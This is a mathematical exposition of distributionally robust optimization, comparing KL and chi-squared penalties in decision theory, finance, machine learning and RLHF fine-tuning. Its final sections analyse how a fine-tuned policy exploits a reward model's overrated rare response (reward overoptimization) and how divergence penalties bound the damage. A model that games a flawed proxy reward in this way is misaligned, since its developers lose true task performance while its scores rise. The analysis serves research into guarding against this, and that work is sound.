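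The proof is short in outline. Variational preferences do not change when every outcome gains the same amount of utility k. The sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks options by an average E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. Together these require φ(x + k) = α(k)φ(x) + β(k), so that shifting φ only rescales it and moves it up or down. Given aversion to uncertainty, the only possibilities are a straight line and −exp(−x/λ). The straight line is ordinary expected utility, and by the Donsker–Varadhan formula the exponential is the KL penalty. (The theorem also needs at least three separate events that matter to the person, and some continuity.)

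So any other divergence must violate the sure-thing principle somewhere. Take three states with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Option A pays 0 in the first and 2.2 in the second, and option B pays 1 in both. In the third state they pay the same. With λ = 5, the worst cases are:

| Shared payoff in the third state | A under KL | B under KL | A under ½χ² | B under ½χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
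| 5 | 2.596 | 2.610 | 2.609 | 2.600 |

B wins both times under KL, but under chi-squared the winner changes with a payoff that the two options share. It is debatable whether that is a fault, because someone who cares about how each outcome compares with the overall average may well want the shared payoff to matter.

### Taste or doubt

The right-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan formula can also be read without an adversary. It equals the guaranteed reward that would be as good as the uncertain reward r to someone who trusts P completely and maximizes the expectation of −exp(−r/λ), a standard utility function for a person who dislikes risk. In this reading λ reflects the person's attitude to risk, rather than doubt about P. Strzalecki notes that choices among bets cannot distinguish the two readings if all the bets are on events without known probabilities.

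A second kind of bet can distinguish multiplier preferences from exponential utility. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first. Suppose a bet on red pays $100, utility is linear in money and λ is 100. Someone with multiplier preferences values the bet on the known urn at $50, because its probabilities are known, and the bet on the unknown urn at −100 log(½ + ½e^(−1)), or about $38. Someone with exponential utility and no doubts about the probabilities would value both at about $38. Strzalecki proposes measuring a person's taste for risk with the known urn, then finding λ from the extra amount they would pay to switch urns.

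The dispute has been sharpest in macroeconomics. Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a model of investors could match both the high average return on stocks and the low return on safe assets, but only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 when consumption follows a random walk. Robert Lucas replied that nobody finds such high values in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages for risky jobs. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) kept Tallarini's equations but reinterpreted the coefficient as a measure of investors' doubt about the model of consumption growth.

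They also judged plausibility by how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from the original one, rather than by whether people dislike risk that much. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on their paper, works this out for 235 quarters of US data. With a coefficient of 50, the adversary lowers average consumption growth from 0.495% to about 0.37% a quarter. By the lecture's formula, a likelihood-ratio test would pick the wrong model about 3% of the time. That makes doubt a much more believable explanation than extreme risk aversion, but the data could still usually rule out the model these investors would be guarding against.

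A third reading is that investors simply hold pessimistic beliefs, which QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* shows could produce the same density ratio in asset prices. Surveys of professional forecasters offer some evidence on this, since they record beliefs directly.

How to set λ depends on whether it represents a taste for caution, which should carry over from one problem to the next, or doubt about P, which should shrink as evidence for P accumulates, so that λ rises. In QuantEcon's calculations, a 5% chance of picking the wrong model corresponds to λ ≈ 4.7 if consumption follows a random walk and to λ ≈ 0.94 if it fluctuates around a trend. Using the same λ in both cases would therefore mean fearing very different amounts of error. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) treats a constant λ as a substantive assumption and identifies the condition on preferences, a uniform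 concern about misspecification, under which λ is the same for every model. λ also depends on the units of reward. If all the rewards double, λ must double to leave the choices unchanged.

Doubt can also come in more than one kind. Hashidate considers an investor with several forecasts who pays attention to two possible errors: each forecast may be wrong, and the weights on the forecasts may be wrong. With a KL price λ for the first and ξ for the second, the value of a bet is approximately

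mean − (average variance within forecasts)/(2λ) − (variance of the mean across forecasts)/(2ξ)

Suppose two equally weighted forecasts both give a normal year an 80% chance. One gives a boom 15% and a crash 5%, and the other gives a boom 5% and a crash 15%. Disagreement between the forecasts accounts for 5% of the variance of a bet that gains 1 in a boom and loses 1 in a crash, but none of the variance of a bet on a normal year. If λ and ξ differ, no single λ fits both bets. If they are equal, the two penalties combine exactly into one KL penalty around the averaged forecast. Hashidate proves that within the power-divergence family, which includes chi-squared, only KL has this property.

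## The chi-squared penalty: when the worst case equals mean minus variance

Under a KL penalty, mean minus variance is usually only an approximation, good for large λ. Under a chi-squared penalty it is the exact worst case, provided no reward lies too far above the mean:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + (λ/2)χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[r] − Var_P(r)/(2λ)

If the adversary must stay inside a ball instead, the deduction is a multiple of the standard deviation:

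min of E_Q[r] subject to χ²(Q‖P) ≤ ρ = E_P[r] − √(ρ·Var_P(r))

When some reward does lie too far above the mean, both formulas give values that no real distribution could produce.

### Deriving both forms

Write m for the mean reward under P, and h for the density ratio minus 1. Because h averages 0 under P, the expected reward under Q is m + E_P[h(r − m)], and χ² is the average of h². The adversary's objective is therefore

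m + E_P[ h(r − m) + (λ/2)h² ]

For each outcome, the expression inside the brackets is a quadratic in h, and it is smallest at h = −(r − m)/λ. These values already average 0 under P, because r − m does, so the probabilities sum to 1 without any adjustment. The worst-case density ratio is

Q/P = 1 − (r − m)/λ

This reweighting lowers the expected reward by Var_P(r)/λ, and the penalty adds back half of that.

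The earlier formula for chi-squared as a supremum over test functions implies that no Q in the ball can change the mean reward by more than √(ρ·Var_P(r)). This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to h and r − m. The adversary reaches this bound by making h a negative multiple of r − m and using the whole radius, which gives the ratio above with λ = √(Var_P(r)/ρ).

A density ratio cannot be negative, and this one is lowest where the reward is highest. The formulas are exact under these conditions:

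- penalty: r_max − m ≤ λ
- ball: r_max − m ≤ √(Var_P(r)/ρ)

Very low rewards never violate them, because they only push the ratio up.

In the four-response example, the highest proxy reward is 9.22 above the mean. The penalty formula is exact when λ is at least 9.22, and the ball formula is exact when ρ is at most about 0.017. At λ = 10, the adversary cuts the probability of response 4 from 0.01 to 0.0008, while the KL adversary cuts it only to 0.004. The worst case is then 0.707.

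### Negative probabilities

Suppose a decision earns 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and λ = 1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9, so mean minus variance/2 is −3.5, although no outcome is below 0.

The high reward is 9 above the mean, far over the limit of λ. Its density ratio in the formula is 1 − 9 = −8, so the formula gives a "probability" of −0.8 for earning 10 and 1.8 for earning 0. The expected reward under these weights is −8, and the penalty adds 4.5.

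A real adversary can at most remove the high reward. The expected reward is then 0 and the penalty is about 0.056, so the true worst case is 0.056. The ball formula fails in the same way. At ρ = 1 it gives 1 − 3 = −2, but the adversary can already remove the high reward at ρ = 1/9, and the worst case stays at 0 for any larger ρ.

Negative weights also mean that raising an outcome's reward can lower mean minus variance/(2λ). The derivative of this formula with respect to an outcome's reward r is p(1 − (r − m)/λ), where p is the outcome's probability under P. This derivative is exactly the weight the formula's adversary gives the outcome, so the score falls as r rises wherever that weight is negative.

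The table varies the high reward in the same gamble, still with λ = 1.

| High reward | Mean − variance/2 | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 5 | −0.625 | 0.056 |
| 10 | −3.5 | 0.056 |

Someone who ranks decisions by mean minus variance/2 would pay to have the prize reduced from 10 to 1.

### Monotone mean-variance preferences

Investors have used mean minus variance to choose portfolios since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s, and the flaw is well known in finance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, illustrate it with two options that pay 1, 2, 3 and 4 and 1, 2, 3 and 5 across four equally likely states. At λ = ½, mean minus variance is 1.25 for the first option and 0.5625 for the second, even though the second pays at least as much in every state.

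They repair this by defining the score as the worst case itself, with the minimum taken only over genuine probability distributions. They call the result monotone mean-variance preferences. It belongs to the variational family from the previous section, with the cost c(Q) equal to (λ/2)χ². It equals the mean minus variance/(2λ) when no reward exceeds the mean by more than λ. Of all the ways to extend the formula beyond that region so that the score never falls when a reward rises, this one gives the lowest score and stays closest to the original formula.

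Maccheroni and colleagues also give a simple way to calculate it. They cap every reward at a level κ, then apply the ordinary formula to the capped rewards. The level κ must be λ above the mean of the capped rewards. For the gamble with a prize of 10 and λ = 1, κ is 1.11. The capped mean and variance are both 0.111, so the formula again gives 0.056.

The same calculation for the proxy rewards in the four-response example gives:

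| λ | Cap κ | Mean − variance/(2λ) | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not needed | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 3.72 | 0.538 | 0.603 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.054 | 0.406 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | −1.639 | 0.150 |

At λ = 3, the mistaken score of 10 for response 4 counts as 3.72. A correct score of 10 would count as 3.72 too, because the adversary reacts only to how high a reward is. As under KL, the adversary can do nothing against a policy that always gives response 4. (When the policy pays the penalty, variance has another role, as a budget for altering the rewards.)

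The two scores can lead to very different portfolios. In one of the paper's portfolio problems, an investor with λ = 0.1 divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with five possible returns, the best of which has a probability of 10%. When the best return is 5%, an investor using either score borrows to hold 208% of wealth in the risky asset. As the best return rises to 200% and nothing else changes, the mean-variance investor cuts this holding to about 6%, while the monotone investor's holding falls to 184% and then stays there. With one risky asset and finitely many states, the monotone investor's position is never smaller than the mean-variance investor's.

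The monotone score sometimes gives no credit for an improvement, a weakness that *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) sets out to fix. In the example with payoffs of 4 and 5 in the last state, the cap is 2.5, so both options score 1.625. An investor who could have the better option for free should presumably take it, although a worst-case reasoner can defend the tie because the adversary has already removed the last state. The KL penalty avoids this problem because its adversary never removes an outcome completely. With that penalty at the same λ, the second option scores higher than the first, though only by about 0.0009.

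### The ball when the condition fails

Capping handles the penalty form. For the ball, *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) gives an exact formula for a list of equally likely rewards. The adversary first sets the probability of some of the highest rewards to zero. If the remaining outcomes have total probability w under P, the radius left for reweighting them is w(1 + ρ) − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then applies to these outcomes, with their own mean and variance.

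In the four-response example at ρ = 0.1, the adversary removes response 4. The other three have a mean proxy reward of 0.687 and a variance of 0.599, and the leftover radius is 0.089. The worst case is 0.687 − √(0.089 × 0.599) = 0.456, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 0.399.

Staib and colleagues wanted to use the formula for problems such as choosing which people in a social network to inform first so that news spreads widely. They had only a limited sample of ways the news might spread. The variance of the outcome was too hard to optimize directly, but the worst case over a ball was tractable.

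### Why small shifts always lead to variance

Every smooth f-divergence behaves like chi-squared when Q is close to P. The Taylor expansion around t = 1 that gave KL ≈ ½χ² works for any smooth f and makes the divergence about ½f″(1)χ². For a large λ, the worst case is then approximately

E_P[r] − Var_P(r)/(2λf″(1))

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove this for smooth penalties generally. KL, reverse KL and ½χ² all have f″(1) = 1, so they give the same deduction at the same large λ. The squared Hellinger distance, with f(t) = (√t − 1)², has f″(1) = ½ and gives twice the deduction. Comparing divergences at equal λ therefore means little unless they have the same f″(1).

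A small amount of this caution usually lowers the variance much more than the mean. The mean is flat at the decision that maximizes it, so a small move away barely changes it. The variance usually isn't flat there, so it starts to fall immediately. Suppose choosing x gives a mean reward of 1 − (x − 1)² with variance x². The best choice without caution is x = 1. At λ = 10 it is x = 0.952, which lowers the mean by 0.2% and the variance by 9%. *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (Gotoh and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern for the rewards in the sample. Tuning λ by average performance alone can therefore miss most of the penalty's effect.

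For the ball, Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, works out the next term as well. If KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ/2, which matches a chi-squared radius of ρ for small shifts, the lowest expected reward is

E_P[r] − √(ρ·Var_P(r)) + κ₃ρ/(6·Var_P(r)) + smaller terms

with κ₃ the average cubed deviation from the mean, as before. The theorem needs rewards without heavy tails. In the four-response example with a KL limit of 0.0053, the standard deviation term alone gives 0.656 and the third-order term raises this to 0.666. The exact value is 0.665.

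Lam was mainly interested in systems that draw from the same distribution many times, such as a queue with random service times. An error in the distribution affects every draw, so it does not average out as random variation does. For the total of 100 independent rewards, the standard deviation is only 10 times that of one reward, because random highs and lows partly cancel. But the worst-case deduction is 100 times as large, because the adversary lowers the expected reward of every draw.

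Total variation isn't smooth at t = 1, and its worst case doesn't depend on the variance. An adversary with a small total variation budget ρ can lower the expected reward by ρ times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Other distances account for how far outcomes move. For the best known of these, the Wasserstein distance, *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) finds that the leading term of the worst-case drop depends on how steeply the reward changes as the outcome moves. If P puts all its probability on one outcome, the variance is zero and a KL or chi-squared adversary can't lower the expected reward, but a Wasserstein adversary can still move the outcome.

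### Where the divergences part

For larger shifts, the shape of f matters. One example is the rare disaster from the previous section, which has probability 1 in 1,000, with λ = 10.

| Loss in the disaster | Its probability under KL | Worst case under KL | Its probability under ½χ² | Worst case under ½χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | −1.4 | 0.6% | −0.17 |
| 100 | 96% | −31.4 | 1.1% | −0.60 |
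| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −931 | 10% | −51 |

The chi-squared adversary only raises the disaster's probability roughly in proportion to the loss. The formula mean minus variance/(2λ) approximates the worst case poorly here under KL, but it is exact under chi-squared in all three rows because the ordinary outcome is never more than 1 above the mean.

Heavy tails make the gap infinite. Suppose the loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. Under KL the worst case is minus infinity for every λ. Under chi-squared with λ = 10 it is −1.54, because the formula requires only a finite variance. The KL answer is useless to someone who fears moderate errors in P, though the chi-squared answer may be too lenient for someone who fears that extreme losses are much more common than P implies.

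When λ is small, chi-squared can be the stricter of the two. With λ = 0.3 in the four-response example, its worst case is 0.150 and the KL worst case is 0.201, because the chi-squared adversary can remove responses 2, 3 and 4 completely for a limited penalty.

Reverse KL also differs in that its adversary can put probability on outcomes that P never produces. In the earlier example, it gives no probability to the fifth response, whose reward is −5, as long as λ is above about 5.6. Below that, it starts moving probability there. The variance under P can't predict this change because it doesn't depend on the rewards of responses that P never produces.

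### Convexity

In machine learning, the variance penalty has a statistical justification. Someone who trains a model on n examples knows its average loss on those examples, but cares about its average loss on new ones. With high probability, the gap between the two averages is at most about a constant times √(variance/n), plus a smaller term. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil therefore proposed minimizing the average loss on the training examples plus a multiple of √(variance/n).

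But this sum is generally not convex, even if every loss is, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, illustrate this with the loss |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, but the standard deviation of this loss is 0.748 at θ = 0 and only 0.707 at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25. Adding twice the standard deviation to the average loss gives 2.70 at the midpoint and 2.66 at the ends, so the sum isn't convex either.

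They replace the sum with the highest average loss over a chi-squared ball of distributions around the sample. For any fixed distribution Q in the ball, the average loss is a sum of convex losses with nonnegative weights, so it is convex. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the objective is convex at any radius. In the example, a radius of 4 lets the adversary put all the weight on the largest loss, so the objective is 2 at θ = 0 and 2.25 at the two other points.

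The variance penalty fails here because it allows negative probabilities. Mean plus standard deviation is also a maximum over weighted sums, but some of the weights may be negative, and a negative multiple of a convex loss curves downward. The negative weights fall on examples whose loss is far below average, so training on the uncorrected formula would push the model to do worse on the examples it handles best. Large neural networks have non-convex losses, so nonnegative weights don't guarantee a convex objective for them, but such weights still prevent this incentive.

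### What Duchi and Namkoong prove

Duchi and Namkoong define chi-squared with the factor of ½ and use a radius of ρ/n. In the notation used here, their radius is 2ρ/n, written ρₙ below. If the losses lie in an interval of length M and have sample variance s², the worst-case average exceeds the ordinary average by an amount between

√(ρₙs²) − Mρₙ and √(ρₙs²)

(or between 0 and √(ρₙs²), if the lower limit is negative). The possible error, Mρₙ, shrinks like 1/n, while the standard deviation term shrinks only like 1/√n. For a large enough sample the upper limit is exact, except with a probability that falls exponentially in n. This follows from the condition at the start of this section, because the ball shrinks as n grows, and √(s²/ρₙ) eventually exceeds the distance from the mean to the smallest loss.

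They also bound the loss on new data. With high probability, the model that minimizes the worst case has an expected loss of at most

the smallest value, over all models, of expected loss + 2√(ρₙ × variance), plus a constant times ρ/n

The method therefore does well if some model has both low expected loss and low variance. Richer families of models require a larger ρ.

In one constructed example, the robust method has a much better theoretical guarantee than plain averaging, but only for very large samples. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is nearly always −1 or 1 and takes the value 0, the true median, with probability 1/√n, where n is the sample size. However large n is, plain averaging has more than an 8% chance of an excess loss of at least 1/√n. The robust method's excess loss is at most 45(log n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. This bound drops below 1/√n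 only when n passes about 330,000, and the authors call the example contrived.

The robust method can also do worse than plain averaging in standard problems, where averaging is close to the best possible method. For large n, the robust estimate has the same variance but is biased. The bias is proportional to √ρ and to how quickly the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best parameters. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and a correct model, that rate of change is zero, so the robust method does as well as plain averaging for large samples.

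### Experiments

Their simulation uses a loss whose variance is smallest at the right answer, which they acknowledge favors the robust method. With 100 samples and moderate noise, the average excess loss was 0.042 for plain averaging and 0.0076 for the robust method. With 1,000 samples, it was 0.0042 for plain averaging and practically zero for the robust method.

The tests on real data are more informative. One task was to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein sequence. The enzyme cut 1,360 of the 6,590 sequences. Duchi and Namkoong trained on nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives their results on the test data, with the radius converted to ρₙ.

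| Radius | Errors overall | Errors on cut sequences | Errors on uncut sequences | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 0.034 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 0.34 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 3.4 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

Most of the gain was on the rarer class. Large losses there have little effect on a plain average because they are few, but they account for much of the variance, and the adversary gives them more weight. The overall improvement was small, about 5 sequences in a test set of 659, and the results varied a good deal between splits.

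In the last column, the model made fewer errors although its logistic loss, the quantity it was trained on, nearly doubled. The authors say they cannot explain this. Part of the reason may be that a radius of 3.4 is not small. An adversary would need a radius of only 3.8 to ignore the uncut sequences entirely. The variance formula would be exact at 3.4 only if the standard deviation of the loss were at least 1.8 times the distance from the mean to the smallest loss. The best result in the table may therefore come more from reweighting the classes than from penalizing variance.

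The other task was to sort 804,414 Reuters news articles into four overlapping categories, using a tenth of them for training. Economics was the rarest category, at about 15% of articles. Plain averaging found 67.6% of the economics articles, and the robust method found 76.8% at a radius of about 2.5. Precision, the share of articles labelled economics that were labelled correctly, fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At a radius of about 25, the robust method found 79.7% of the economics articles, but precision fell to 74.8%. A ball that large allows the adversary to concentrate on 4% of the articles, and a model that concentrates on its hardest 4% gets worse at the rest.

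Each step of this method requires the loss on every training example, because the adversary's weights depend on all the losses. Levy and colleagues instead let the adversary reweight a small random batch. This underestimates the worst case, since a batch usually misses some of the worst examples. They prove that the shortfall shrinks like 1/n for the chi-squared penalty, where n is now the batch size, but their bound for the ball shrinks only like √((log n)/n), slightly slower than 1/√n. In experiments with linear classifiers on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the shortfall was negligible even with batches of 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the full data set. Such small batches make chi-squared balls practical for large data sets, including collections of preference comparisons.

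## When the policy pays the penalty: the adversary changes the rewards

In fine-tuning, the policy pays the divergence, and it moves probability toward high rewards instead of low ones. The Donsker–Varadhan formula still applies, but with its signs reversed. Replacing r with −r and multiplying both sides by −1 gives

max over π of E_π[r] − λKL(π‖π_ref) = λ log E_ref[exp(r/λ)]

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The same substitution for chi-squared gives

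max over π of E_π[r] − (λ/2)χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r)/(2λ)

Variance now adds to the score, so the formulas that represented caution when an adversary changed the distribution represent optimism here. A developer therefore can't cite them as evidence that a KL penalty makes fine-tuning cautious.

The optimism remains when the variance in reward comes from the reward model's mistakes. Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. With a KL penalty and λ = 0.5, the best policy raises the mean proxy reward by 2 and incurs a penalty of 1, so its penalized score rises by 1 while its true reward does not change.

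The policies that reach these maxima are also mirror images of the earlier worst cases. Under KL, the density ratio of policy to reference is proportional to exp(r/λ). Under chi-squared, it is 1 + (r − m)/λ, where m is the mean reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared ratio would be negative for any reward more than λ below m, so that formula is exact only if no reward is that low. In the four-response example, λ must be at least 0.78, compared with 9.22 for the distribution adversary's formula. If λ is below 0.78, the policy gives the worst responses zero probability.

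### Rewriting the penalty

The protection comes from applying duality to the penalty alone, with the policy held fixed. For KL, the Donsker–Varadhan bound on a divergence says that

λKL(π‖π_ref) = max over Δ of E_π[Δ] − λ log E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)]

Here Δ can be any function of the response. Subtracting both sides from the expected proxy reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[r] − λKL(π‖π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ] + λ log E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)]

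The right-hand side is a game against the reward adversary, who subtracts Δ from the proxy reward r and incurs a penalty for doing so. If Δ is the actual reward error, r − Δ is the true reward.

One can turn this into a guarantee in two lines. For any policy and any reward error,

true reward = (E_π[r] − λD_f) − (E_π[Δ] − λD_f)

where D_f is the divergence of π from π_ref. The first bracket is the penalized score. The second is at most the maximum of E_π[Δ] − λD_f over all policies. If that maximum is zero or less, the policy's true reward is at least its penalized score. This holds for every policy, including one that is only partly trained.

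The set of reward errors that meet this condition is the penalty's robust set. The maximum is the same optimization as in fine-tuning, with Δ in place of r, so the sign-reversed formulas give the conditions directly:

- KL: E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1
- chi-squared: E_ref[Δ] + Var_ref(Δ)/(2λ) ≤ 0

Brekelmans and colleagues derive the KL condition and treat chi-squared as one of a wider family of divergences. The chi-squared condition is exact when no error is more than λ below the mean error. Otherwise it is stricter than necessary, because it treats underestimates as dangerous. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.01, and the reward model scores it 50 too low and scores every other response correctly. With λ = 1, the left-hand side of the chi-squared condition is about 11.9. But the true reward is never below the proxy, so the error cannot break the guarantee, and the exact maximum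 is about −0.005.

### Allowing for errors outside the set

The penalty is zero at the reference policy, so any error Δ in the robust set must satisfy E_ref[Δ] ≤ 0. If a reward model overrates the reference policy's responses even slightly on average, its error is outside the set at every λ. The error in the four-response example is outside the set for this reason, since its mean is 0.10.

This is less serious than it sounds, because one can subtract a constant from the proxy without changing the policy. More generally, write ε for the maximum of E_π[Δ] − λD_f over all policies. The guarantee then becomes

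true reward ≥ penalized score − ε

In the example with normally distributed errors, ε is 1, which cancels the gain of 1 in the penalized score. The guarantee is then that the true reward hasn't fallen, which is correct.

A larger λ lowers ε but also lowers the penalized score. Developers don't know Δ, so they can't calculate ε and pick the λ that balances the two. They need other information about the error, such as its average square under the reference policy, from which they can derive a bound using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

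### The worst reward functions

For each policy, one can write down an error in the robust set for which the guarantee holds with equality:

- KL: Δ = λ log(π/π_ref)
- chi-squared: Δ = λ(π/π_ref − 1) − (λ/2)χ²

In both cases, the average of Δ under π equals the penalty. The adversary lowers the rewards of responses that the policy has made more likely and raises those of responses it has made less likely. The constant in the chi-squared formula keeps Δ inside the robust set, and the corresponding constant for KL is zero.

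The two adversaries cut rewards by very different amounts. If a policy makes a response 10 times as likely, the KL adversary cuts its reward by 2.3λ and the chi-squared adversary cuts it by 9λ minus the constant. At 100 times as likely, the KL cut is 4.6λ and the chi-squared cut is 99λ minus the constant.

If the policy maximizes expected reward minus the penalty, the adversary's changes make all responses equally rewarding. Under KL, the best policy has λ log(π/π_ref) = r − λ log E_ref[exp(r/λ)]. The adversary subtracts this from r, which leaves the same reward, λ log E_ref[exp(r/λ)], for every response. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved this indifference property and compared it to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching among the options in use, given the other's strategy.

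Under a chi-squared penalty, indifference can fail for responses that the policy no longer gives. Their altered rewards may be lower than the rest, but their probability is already zero, so the policy can't reduce it further. Indifference also fails when the policy is not yet optimal, and Brekelmans and colleagues use this to check training. If r − λ log(π/π_ref) varies between responses to the same prompt, the policy has not yet maximized its KL-penalized objective.

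### The four responses again

The next table gives the best policies for the four-response example. Two of them use λ = 1, one with the KL penalty and one with the chi-squared penalty. The other KL policy uses λ ≈ 3.24, chosen so that its mean proxy reward matches that of the chi-squared policy.

| | Reference | KL, λ = 1 | KL, λ ≈ 3.24 | ½χ², λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% |
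| Response 2 | 30% | 0.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Response 3 | 19% | 0.6% | 23.8% | 42.2% |
| Response 4 | 1% | 98.8% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.78 | 9.89 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Mean true reward | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.21 |

With λ = 1, the KL policy gives the overrated response almost every time. The chi-squared policy gives it about a tenth of the time and nearly doubles the true reward. When the two policies have the same mean proxy reward, the KL policy still gives response 4 more often and response 3, the best one, much less often. The KL ratio grows exponentially with the reward, so it increases the probability of a response scored 10 far more than one scored 2. The chi-squared ratio grows only linearly, so more of that policy's gain comes from moderately good responses.

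The adversary's changes help explain the difference. With λ = 1, the worst reward function in the KL robust set gives all four responses a reward of 5.41, and the worst in the chi-squared set gives them all 1.51. The KL adversary therefore cuts the score of response 4 by 4.59 and the chi-squared adversary cuts it by 8.49, while the actual error is 10.

Using the real error to calculate ε gives the true reward each policy is guaranteed to have:

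| Policy | Penalized score | ε | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 1 | 5.407 | 5.399 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| KL, λ ≈ 3.24 | 1.269 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| ½χ², λ = 1 | 1.506 | 0.595 | 0.911 | 1.210 |

Only the chi-squared guarantee exceeds 0.68, the true reward of the reference policy.

In this example, the KL policy does worse than the chi-squared policy even when λ is tuned. The KL policy's true reward peaks at about 0.77, near λ = 4.2, while the chi-squared policy's stays close to 1.36 for every λ between 0.28 and 0.78. But the chi-squared penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization if λ is too small. When λ is 0.08 or less, the chi-squared policy gives response 4 every time, and its true reward is zero.

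The example also favors chi-squared by making the rare, high-scoring response worthless. If response 4's true reward were 10, the KL policy with λ = 1 would earn 9.89 and the chi-squared policy only 2.23. Neither policy would change, because both depend only on the proxy rewards and the reference probabilities. Chi-squared is the better choice here only because high scores on rare responses are more likely to be wrong than right.

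### Which errors each penalty covers

Equivalently, the robust set contains Δ exactly when E_π[Δ] ≤ λD_f(π‖π_ref) for every policy π. A policy's penalty is therefore the largest average overestimate under that policy that the guarantee can cover.

Apply this to a policy that always gives one response with reference probability p. Its KL divergence is log(1/p) and its ½χ² is (1/p − 1)/2. These set limits on how much the proxy can overrate that response:

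| Reference probability | Limit under KL | Limit under ½χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69λ | 0.5λ |
| 0.01 | 4.6λ | 49.5λ |
| One in a million | 13.8λ | about 500,000λ |

To cover an error of 10 on response 4, λ must therefore be at least 2.17 under KL but only 0.20 under chi-squared. These conditions are necessary, but meeting the limit exactly also requires the proxy to underrate the other responses, because the condition has to hold for all policies at once.

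The first row shows that neither robust set contains the other. For a response with a reference probability of one half, KL covers a larger overestimate than χ² does. In the example, a policy that never gives response 1 and keeps the others in their reference proportions has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a ½χ² of 0.5. If the proxy's main error is to underrate a common response and overrate the rest, KL gives slightly more protection at the same λ.

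### From one decision to many

Ortega and Lee studied bounded rationality, the behaviour of decision-makers who can't evaluate every option. A common model assumes that these decision-makers maximize expected utility minus a KL penalty for departing from a prior policy. Ortega and Lee showed that this is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who lowers the utility of each option but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. They concluded that randomizing protects the decision-maker, because an adversary can do more damage to someone who concentrates on a few options.

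They also noted that one formula covers optimism and pessimism. With β = 1/λ, the maximized score is (1/β) log E_ref[exp(βr)], and a negative β gives the distribution adversary's worst case. The score approaches the lowest reward as β goes to −∞, the mean reward as β goes to 0, and the highest reward as β goes to +∞.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* extends the argument to tasks with many steps, in which a policy chooses an action in each state. It covers any objective that is concave in the frequencies with which the policy visits state-action pairs, including penalties on those frequencies. It also proves that the best regularized policy is an optimal policy, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward function. For a single prompt with a KL penalty, however, this result is nearly uninformative, because the adversary makes every response equally rewarding and every policy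 is optimal for a constant reward.

The same paper tested policies trained on deliberately wrong rewards. On a simulated pendulum task, the experimenters raised every reward of −5 or less by about 5, trained policies with different amounts of entropy regularization (a bonus for randomness), and scored them on the original reward. Some regularization improved the result, but too much made it worse. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot after raising every reward of 0 or less by about 3. The tests are useful because the training rewards really were wrong, but the errors affected bad outcomes generally, whereas a reward model's most harmful errors are often on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

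Brekelmans and colleagues connected these results and worked out the shapes of the robust sets, which they plotted for a choice between two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the adversary can cut one action's reward by at most λ log 2, and it approaches that maximum only by raising the other action's reward without limit. At λ = 10, the maximum is 6.9 and the edge of the robust set is almost a straight line, so the adversary can make nearly any cut if it raises the other reward by the same amount. At λ = 0.1, the maximum is 0.07 and the set is close to a rectangle containing only reward functions at least as high as the original.

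The slope of the edge at the worst reward function also gives the policy's odds of choosing one action over the other. As λ falls, the policy becomes nearly deterministic and the edge there becomes nearly vertical or horizontal.

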